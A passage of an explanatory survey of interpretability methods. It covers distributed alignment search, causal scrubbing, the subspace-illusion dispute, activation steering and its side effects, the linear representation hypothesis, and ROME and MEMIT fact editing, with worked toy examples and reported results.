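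They got a different result with BERT, a language model. They had trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They proposed one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00. But the subspace for the second variable contained a smaller one that held the identity of a word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The model had stored the two words instead of whether the first implies the second, much as L might store 3 and 5 instead of 8.

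A large rotation has so many adjustable numbers that DAS may also succeed by chance. In untrained networks, DAS could raise IIA when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, but not when the layer was small. More flexible maps make the problem worse. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can fit any algorithm to a network. A later section covers their proof.

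### DAS in larger models

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Ordinary DAS requires the researcher to choose how many coordinates to swap, so they developed Boundless DAS, which learns this number too. They tested four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

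| What the algorithm computes on the way to the answer | Best IIA | Approximate baseline with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly, so the algorithms that check the limits did about as well as we could expect. IIA can exceed task accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state. Each variable took up only 5 to 10% of the dimensions at its location.

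Reusing a learned rotation in new conditions gives better evidence. A rotation trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 0.94 with those limits and 0.95 with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. Rotations for the algorithm with two checks still scored 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant text before the question, and the same when they changed the answers from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False". In a model of the same size with random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the more common answer, but that score fell to 0 in all the transfer tests.

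DAS doesn't always find the proposed variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes using DAS to look for the carried digit in two checkpoints of a language model doing four-digit arithmetic. IIA on new problems was 1.6% for one checkpoint and 12.5% for the other. It was also low on the problems used for tuning (3.1% and 9.4%), so overfitting does not explain the failure. The model may still have a variable for the carry, because Boundless DAS can miss variables that a network stores in a highly nonlinear way, as Wu and colleagues point out. A later section compares DAS with other methods on the RAVEL and MIB benchmarks.

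### Causal scrubbing

While an interchange intervention usually tests a predicted change in behaviour, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests predictions that swaps will have no effect. It makes as many swaps as possible that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right, and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

When the addition network runs on the input (1, 2, 4), the hypothesis implies that the activation at L can be replaced with the one from any input where a + b = 3, such as (0, 3, 9). The activation that stores c can come from any input where c = 4, such as (6, 6, 4), and activations that play no role in the hypothesis can come from any input. After all these replacements, the output should still be 7.

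The procedure works backwards from the output. For each variable in the hypothesis, it picks a random input that gives the variable the same value, then does the same for the variables it depends on. A single run may therefore combine activations from many inputs. These replacements are called resample ablations. Redwood Research prefers them to replacing activations with zeros or averages because they keep a component's usual range of values.

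One of its test cases was a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while a third head checks that no bracket closes before it has opened.

A follow-up post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, scores hypotheses by the percentage of loss recovered, where loss measures how bad the predictions are. This percentage can make a hypothesis look better than it is. Suppose that on a set of yes-or-no questions, a model has a loss of 0 when intact, 4 when its answers are shuffled among the inputs, and 1 after scrubbing. The hypothesis then recovers 75% of the loss. But assigning a probability of 50% to every answer gives a loss of only 0.69, so the scrubbed model does worse than guessing without seeing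 the input.

A false hypothesis can also pass. If L stores a and b separately, replacing (1, 2) with (0, 3) still gives an output of 7. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't rule out every false hypothesis, because it only tests which inputs the network treats as equivalent. A vague hypothesis passes easily because it permits few swaps. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while watching the score.

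### The subspace illusion and the reply

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out that a swap can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. A high IIA therefore may not mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis, although *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) interprets it that way.

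Their toy network copies a number x to its output y through three neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The signal passes through h₃. The neuron h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output (it is *disconnected*). The neuron h₂ could affect the output but is always zero (it is *dormant*). To patch along a single direction v of length 1, one computes

h(new) = h(base) + (v·h(source) − v·h(base)) v

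Let the base be x = 1, the source x = 5, and v the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching along v changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. A successful swap of x would give the same output, but here h₃ is still 1. The patch uses the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to switch on h₂, which no ordinary input does.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find two directions for the position signal that the S-Inhibition heads send to the Name Movers in the IOI task, one in the neurons of an MLP between these heads and one in the residual stream just after that MLP. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected. They measured the percentage by which patching each direction reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A reduction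 above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which was the aim of the patch.

| What the patch replaces | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted part of a direction as disconnected if the Name Movers can't read it. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, even though that part can't influence the output on its own. Patching the whole MLP has slightly the opposite effect. They even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They acknowledge that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they expect to find such directions in any MLP between two communicating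 components, and they doubt that all of these MLPs are involved. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream and checking its results against other kinds of evidence.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and they regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. The percentage in the table can also exaggerate an effect, because lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% in the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half the logit difference is a lot for one component, since three components with the same effect would change the answer.

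Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the toy network, they take the genuine direction, (0, 0, 1), and remove its disconnected part, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to just 1.8, but the effect is weak only because the vector is shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1 changes the activations to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, which weakens their case, although they expected rescaling to strengthen it. The diagonal direction also passes the rescaled test, so the toy network doesn't show whether the test works.

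Their more general argument is better. Ordinary activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine direction may well have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues accept that in the toy network, the choice of coordinates even determines which direction looks genuine. They reply that getting the same result in a real model would require mixing the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

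Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for factual recall, where patching along one direction could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's group trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. DAS could then succeed by finding any direction that returns the source's answer, and only tests on other facts would show whether the direction does more than that.

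The two groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, IIA was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. No single head in that layer had an IIA above about 0%, and swapping the two known S-Inhibition heads there together gave an IIA below 20%. The position signal therefore seems to be spread over more heads than the published circuit includes.

### Activations outside the normal range

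A swap can combine values that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the normal activations for some category fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, a swap that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces the point (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so lies outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside a region of almost any shape, except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also found activations outside the normal range when they tested Boundless DAS and two other common methods on real models.

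A difference between altered and natural activations is often harmless. If it has no effect on later layers, it can't affect the output, although it may still matter for a claim about an intermediate step. The harmful case resembles the subspace illusion. In a toy network by Grant and colleagues, inputs of class A get a positive score and inputs of class B get zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation makes its score positive, as intended. But for one of the two class B inputs, the whole score comes from a neuron that is inactive for every natural input of either class. When Grant and colleagues move the altered activation back to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, the effect disappears.

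A swap may also have side effects that the test doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the toy network, the same intervention produces class A in some contexts but an unrelated class C in others, even though those contexts alone would not produce C.

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose changes how DAS learns its rotation. Suppose a swap should produce an activation with variables u and w. They average natural activations that have those values and penalise the rotation if the swapped activation is far from this average:

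total loss = ε × (distance from the natural average) + (DAS loss)

In a repeat of the Alpaca experiment, small values of ε brought the swapped activations closer to the normal range without lowering IIA. On artificial data, training the rotation on a version of the distance term alone reduced a measure of the gap between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. These rotations also worked better on classes not seen in training, and across the runs a larger gap was associated with worse transfer.

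Keeping activations close to normal makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. Testing an intervention in every possible context isn't feasible either. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move activations from the normal range and repeat the interventions in a variety of contexts.

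## Adding directions to activations to steer a model

In the toy network by Grant and colleagues, adding the average difference between two classes to an activation changed the class that the network reported. Researchers steer language models in the same way. They pick a layer and add a vector to the residual stream there while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. This kind of steering adds the same vector whatever the activation is, whereas an interchange intervention inserts a value from one particular source run.

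### Where the vector comes from

The most common recipe is a difference of means. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrate it with honesty. A researcher runs the model on "Is the sky often blue?" followed by "Yes", then on the same question followed by "No", and records the activation at the answer each time. Over n such pairs,

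v = (1/n) Σ [a(honest answer) − a(dishonest answer)]

Another way to find v is to train it by gradient descent. The model's weights stay fixed while the entries of v are adjusted so that the model gives a higher probability to example responses that show the behaviour. Training takes into account how the model responds to the vector, as well as the kind of difference between texts that a difference of means records. v can also be the direction along which the activations vary most, the weights of a linear classifier, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which a later section covers.

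When researchers build a steering vector from recorded activations, its success depends a lot on where they read the activations. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared several choices on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tried to make the models mention a given thing, adopt a style, refuse, or talk nonsense, and counted an answer as a success only if it was also readable. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over answers that showed the behaviour.

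This is surprising, because the answers visibly contain what the vector is supposed to produce. Ye and colleagues conclude that the best activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour. To steer towards dogs, for example, they give the model an instruction and several examples about dogs, then read the activation at the end of the unfinished sentence "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Activations taken at this point worked best in all three models.

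Some methods vary the strength with the input, which researchers call conditional steering. A weight edit can have the same effect. Suppose the last matrix W of an MLP turns the neuron activations n into the output Wn. If someone replaces W with W + vuᵀ, the output becomes

Wn + (u·n)v

which adds the vector v with a strength that depends on the current activations. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows that a much-discussed weight edit was of this type. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had edited a small Qwen model to stop it from getting stuck in loops when solving maths problems. Many people saw this as a new ability to edit weights directly, but the edit was equivalent to conditional steering along a direction that Astra had built from short texts with and without repetition.

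Other methods rotate the activation towards the target direction, which keeps its length the same. For example, an activation of (3, 4) has length 5. Adding 5 units of the target direction (1, 0) gives (8, 4), which has a length of about 8.9. Rotating the original activation towards the target direction could give (4, 3), which still has length 5.

### The linear representation hypothesis

People often treat a steering vector as the model's own representation of a concept. The *linear representation hypothesis* encourages this reading. As Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, defines it, the hypothesis is that directions in activation space correspond to the high-level concepts that a network uses. Hewitt quotes two tenets from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic:

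- *Composition as addition*: the network represents several concepts together by adding their vectors.
- *Intensity as scaling*: a longer vector means that the concept is more intense, or that the model is more confident of it. If a text is probably about Monday but the reference is ambiguous, the Monday vector should be shorter.

A strong version of the hypothesis applies this to every concept, and a weak version only to some.

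There is evidence for the weak version. Linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and researchers have linked truthfulness, sentiment and refusal to single directions. But even if every concept had a direction, a direction that changes behaviour might not represent a concept.

### How often steering works

*Contrastive activation addition*, the difference-of-means method in the honesty example, worked well on average in early tests. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was the first study of how much the effect varied between individual examples. Some behaviours hardly changed, and some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. Part of the variation came from superficial details, such as which token stood for the desired answer and where that answer appeared. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when they pushed the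 model towards behaviour it does not normally show, which is often the purpose of steering.

Braun and colleagues followed this up using the same model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and 36 sets of two-choice questions. They measured how much steering changed the logit of the desired answer minus the logit of the other one. Steering increased this difference on average, but decreased it for about a third of the questions. Across behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

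They found two properties of the training activations that predict success. The first is whether the differences within individual pairs point in roughly the same direction as their average. Suppose two pairs differ by (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The average is (1, 0), and each difference is almost parallel to it, with a cosine similarity of 0.995 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is again (1, 0), but the cosine similarity is only 0.32, so the same steering vector describes neither pair well. The second property is how cleanly the activations with and without the behaviour separate along v.

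Braun (2026) argues in a master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that steering is unreliable where a single direction is too simple to approximate how the model represents the behaviour. The results fit this explanation, but they come from one older model choosing between two given answers. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) similarly complain in *Steering off Course* that most studies in the wider literature had reported results on only a few models.

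### Loss of fluency and other side effects

Stronger steering usually produces more of the intended behaviour but worse text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the target concept, how well it addressed the original request and how fluent it was. Other tests covered knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety.

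These are the average changes for 50 concepts in the smaller model, with English prompts and each method at its best overall strength:

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt, written by another language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Vector trained on example responses | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
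| Trained vectors at every layer, with strength depending on the activations | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The difference of means lowered relevance and fluency each by almost as much as it raised the target concept. The last method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but its answers strayed further from the request. Yang and colleagues combined eleven kinds of side effect into one score and found that, in both models, any steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had more side effects. AxBench, an earlier benchmark that a later section covers, had measured side effects only on relevance and fluency. One practical advantage of steering is that its strength is adjustable.

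Steering results in one language can also fail to hold in others. When Yang and colleagues tested the vectors on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, the difference of means still gained 0.31 on the target concept, but it now lost 0.61 on relevance and 0.58 on fluency, which measuring the concept alone would have missed.

Steering one behaviour can also change others while the text stays readable. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each behaviour affected a set of 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They used difference-of-means vectors and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. For each vector, they varied α over a range that left the text intact, had another model score the answers from 1 to 4, and fitted a line to the scores against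 α.

Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on another in 33% to 50% of pairs, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect across the range of steering strengths was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single pattern, mostly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects.

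Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two steering vectors is a poor predictor of their side effects. If a model expressed each behaviour in proportion to the projection of its activations onto that behaviour's steering vector, steering with A's vector would change behaviour B by α(v₍A₎·v₍B₎), and steering with B's vector would change A by the same amount. But in 18 to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No similarity measure can predict this difference, because it gives the same value in both directions. The best measure explained 23% of the variation. Similarity to the refusal vector also did not predict the effect on refusal, so a low similarity does not show that a vector is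 safe.

Ong and colleagues got better predictions by using one vector to steer the model and a different one to detect side effects. They learned from ordinary text how a change at the steering layer affects activations four or five layers later, where a linear classifier estimated the effect on the other behaviour. In 68 to 78% of the cases it flagged, the method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease. Linear approximations are therefore useful for predicting side effects, even though a behaviour's steering vector is a poor guide to how the model detects that behaviour.

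### Changing a state or pushing towards an answer

When steering works, it might put the model into the state it would naturally be in when performing the task, or it might push later layers towards the right output in some other way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*

Suppose a model has stored the number 5, and the next instruction is to double it. If an edit changes the stored 5 to a 7, the model should answer 14. If the next instruction is to add 3 instead, the same edit should make it answer 10. An edit that only pushed the model towards answering "14" would do so under both instructions.

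Shih and colleagues built a version of this test with a known right answer. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to keep track of it. At the token where the model had written this bit, they changed the activation to the pattern typical of the opposite bit but left the visible text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another. Random edits of the same dimension had this effect about 2% of the time.

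With only two possible values, an edit that pushed towards a fixed answer could sometimes look right, so they ran further checks. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the model gave the answer for the actual move more often than the answer for the other one, by 57 percentage points under one set of rules and 68 under the other. They also inserted an activation from a real example whose next bit differed from the one now required. Under the first set of rules, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the old continuation in 20%. A Mistral model of the same size gave even clearer results. The edit had therefore changed a value that the model then used.

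The edit added a difference between average activations, restricted to a small subspace. So a difference of means can change a state, at least in favourable conditions like these, where the model had been trained to write the state at a known place.

They then tried *function vectors*, a form of steering based on averages. A function vector is built by finding attention heads whose outputs help the model perform a task, then averaging those outputs over prompts that demonstrate the task. On the first set of rules, a function vector produced the desired next state in 64% of new examples, close to the rate for the direct edit. But at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that the direct edit had used. The function vector therefore did not write the same state directly, though later layers might still convert it into that state.

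The main comparison used ordinary language tasks: Qwen put verbs into the past tense, and Llama translated English into Spanish. Each correct prompt contained ten examples of the task. A shuffled version paired the examples with the wrong answers, such as "dog" with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". Shih and colleagues ran the model on the shuffled prompt and tried to restore the right answer by changing the activation at the final token.

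Their reference was to replace this activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. They scored other interventions by the share of the reference gain they produced, where the gain is the increase in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative:

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation at the chosen layer and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
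| Correct activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its effective strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Replacing one layer's activation thus gave less than 2% of the reference gain. The vectors that worked were much longer than the natural change, which is the distance between the activations for the shuffled and correct prompts. In Qwen, the vector was 210.80 long and the median natural change was 2.74, a ratio of 77. In Llama, the lengths were 20.22 and 0.78, a ratio of 26. In these two cases, successful steering did not recreate the model's natural activation at that layer.

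Some of this gap comes from the choice of reference. The reference replaces the final token's activation at every remaining layer, including the last, which determines the output, so it gives exactly the answer that the correct prompt would have given. The one-layer replacement was made at the seventh or eighth layer, and later layers could still use the wrong examples at earlier tokens. The model may build its representation of the task in later layers, or spread it over several tokens. Shih and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested only one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there.

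They also tested whether any vector of the same length would have the same effect. In Llama, four other directions of that length scored between −0.316 and 0.085, so the function vector's direction mattered. In Qwen, a random direction scored 0.175, but three other directions built from task activations scored between 0.612 and 0.665, higher than the function vector's 0.544. The Qwen vector's score therefore doesn't show that it was specific to the past tense.

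Two further experiments suggest that the vector does not quickly set up a lasting task state. If it did, subtracting the vector a few layers later should barely weaken the steering effect, but early subtraction removed it. In the second experiment, the researchers changed which labels stood for which answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not switch to match the new labels, and part of it remained tied to the old label.

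### Different vectors with similar effects

To infer a model's representation from a vector's effect on behaviour, we need some reason to think that other vectors would not have the same effect. Suppose the logit difference for polite over rude answers is 2h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the components of the activation. Adding the vector (1, 0) raises it by 2. So does adding (−1, 4), because −2 + 4 = 2, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.24. They differ by (−2, 4), which has no effect on the logit difference.

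Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this argument. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the logits change with each entry of the activation. For small changes, steering shifts the logits by αJv. If J sends some vector v₀ to zero, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and the same is true of every multiple of v₀. The outputs then cannot single out v, which is what it means for a steering vector to be non-identifiable.

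The algebra is correct, but the conclusion relies on a linear approximation, and Shih and colleagues found that effective vectors can be many times larger than natural changes. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so the conclusion holds across prompts only if v₀ has no effect on any of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86 to 94% of the dimensions are inactive, but they base this on how activations vary rather than on J, and they acknowledge that they have not shown the two to be the same.

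They tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random vector at right angles to v made little difference to automatic scores for the trait. The average effect size was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible (an effect size of 1 is a difference of one standard deviation). But in a separate test with different kinds of prompt, the effect size reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy scoring.

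With added vectors as long as v, the logits still shifted by 54% to 105% as much as they did from steering itself. The steered models therefore sounded similarly polite or formal, but their full output differed. This supports only a weaker claim than the theorem's exact equivalence, but the weaker claim matters more in practice because researchers usually judge a steering vector by a trait score.

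Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference of means with the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their results differed by an effect size of only 0.19. Such a comparison can mislead, because two vectors with little effect would also produce similar results.

Braun and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't have this problem. They built vectors from seven prompt formats, with and without instructions and worked examples. All seven formats shifted the model toward the desired answer on average, and none was clearly best, yet vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. With 200 or more examples, repeated samples in the same format gave almost identical vectors, so the differences between formats were not due to a shortage of data. In 2024, jacob g w had already reported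 on the forum LessWrong that one model can have several steering vectors that trigger very similar behaviours.

### One direction with several effects

Hewitt trained a single vector v and four strengths so that adding α₁v to a model's activations steered it towards one task, α₂v towards another, and so on for four tasks. One of the tasks was to write responses with a negative sentiment. Training rewarded the desired responses and penalised large changes to the model's predictions. At each strength, the vector steered the model towards only one of the tasks. This contradicts the idea that scaling a vector changes only how strongly the model expresses the same concept.

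A few ordinary neurons are enough to produce this kind of behaviour. Let x be the strength along v, and let r(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The combination

r(x − 1) − 2r(x − 2) + r(x − 3)

is 1 at x = 2 but 0 at x = 4. Replacing 1, 2 and 3 with 3, 4 and 5 gives a combination that is 0 at x = 2 and 1 at x = 4. If each combination triggers a different behaviour, doubling the strength switches from one to the other. This is only an illustration of how it could happen, not an account of what the vector did in Hewitt's models.

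Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered a model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. This contradicts composition as addition. He concludes that interpretability and safety researchers shouldn't rely on the linear representation hypothesis, and should expect networks to process interventions in complex ways.

One objection is that gradient descent can find strange vectors unrelated to how the model represents concepts. Vectors from average activations or sparse autoencoders might be more natural, and only natural vectors would count against the hypothesis. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too. He also cites evidence, including his companion note *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less. A critic who still thinks the distinction matters would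 need to define naturalness and show that the definition excludes his examples.

Better steering doesn't make a vector more natural, so that part of the reply is weak. The point about averages is stronger, and experiments by Shih and colleagues support it. Their function vectors came from averages but had to be 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change. If naturalness means staying close to the changes that ordinary prompts produce, those vectors aren't natural either.

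But Hewitt set out to find directions with these properties, so his results don't show how common such directions are. Ong and colleagues varied the strength of ordinary difference-of-means vectors and found only minor departures from a straight line, as long as the text remained readable. Treating intensity as scaling may therefore be a good approximation for many vectors over a moderate range. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but his experiments show that we can't assume this for a new vector, or for a familiar vector at a new strength, without testing it.

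### What successful steering shows about the model

If a vector changes the target behaviour on new prompts, it is a cause of that behaviour under the conditions tested. This may be enough to control the model if the side effects are acceptable. To show that the effect depends on the vector's direction, a researcher also has to test vectors of the same length that point in other directions, including vectors for other tasks. The effect passed this test in the translation experiment with Llama but failed it in the verb-tense experiment with Qwen.

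Neither result shows that the model normally uses the vector to represent the concept. To show that, an experiment must find that later computation uses the edited value as the concept would require, as when the Qwen model applied the next move to the edited state. This is much harder to test for behaviours such as honesty or politeness, because no rule specifies the next step so exactly.

Steering can still reveal specific information that the researcher didn't put into the vector. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The researchers ran both versions on random text, took the difference between their activations on the first few tokens, and added it back to the model. The model then produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data. The random text was unrelated to the subject,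 so the information must have come from the change in the model. This is good evidence that the difference carries traces of the training data, though it doesn't show how the fine-tuned model uses them.

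## Editing weights to change stored facts and behaviours

Researchers edit a model's weights when they want to add or remove a fact permanently, because a changed weight affects every later input, while a steering vector works only as long as someone keeps adding it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), partly to test a hypothesis about where language models store facts. In one of their examples, GPT-2 XL correctly places the Space Needle in Seattle, and an edit can change its answer to Paris.

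### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for where a model stores a fact using *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". They then restored one activation at a time to its normal value and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

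Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Restoring late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction is computed from there.

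Meng and colleagues also tested whether the effect of restoring an early activation depended on the MLPs. They restored the activation but froze the MLPs at that token at their noisy values. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

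### Writing one fact into an MLP

ROME treats the neuron activations that enter an MLP's last matrix, W, as a *key* and the matrix's output as the *value* stored under that key. The edit then has three steps:

1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the neuron activations at the last token. This is the key k.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output vector v that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to its predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
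3. Replace W with a matrix W′ for which W′k = v, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the keys already in use, and write W′ = W + D. If W was the best fit to the old pairs, the change adds ‖DK‖² to the squared error on them. We want this to be small, but we also need Dk = r, where r = v − Wk is the gap between the wanted output and the present one. Let C = KKᵀ, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Each row d of D then has to minimise dCdᵀ while d·k equals the matching entry of r. Setting the derivative to zero makes d proportional to kᵀC⁻¹, and the condition on d·k fixes its size, so

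W′ = W + r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, which is what "rank-one" means.

In a toy case with two neurons and one output, W = (2, 5) and k = (1, 1), so the output is 7, and we want 12. If the old keys use the first neuron more than the second, C might have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula then adds (1, 4) to W, giving (3, 9) and an output of 12. Adding (2.5, 2.5) would also give 12, but it would raise the error on the old keys by 31.25 instead of 20.

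For another key q, the edit adds r multiplied by (kᵀC⁻¹q)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). In the toy case, the key (1, 0) gets a fifth of the change. A ROME edit is therefore a form of conditional steering, like the edit of the Qwen model that ZhiW analysed, because it adds a fixed vector scaled by how well the current activations match the key. If another tower in Seattle has a key similar to the Space Needle's, part of the edit will apply to it too.

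*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that any linear transformation can be treated as an associative memory, so the algebra doesn't show that the model uses W as a store of facts. That paper applied ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a non-transformer architecture.

### Editing many facts at once

MEMIT, a 2022 successor to ROME by Meng and colleagues, can insert thousands of facts. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and those of R the gaps to close. Instead of requiring every new pair to fit exactly, MEMIT minimises the error on old and new pairs together, ‖DK‖² + ‖DK₁ − R‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

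D = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In the toy case, this raises the output by about 2.8 instead of 5, unless we give the new fact more weight than the old ones. MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers. With five layers, the first makes a fifth of the required change, the second makes a quarter of what remains, and so on.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

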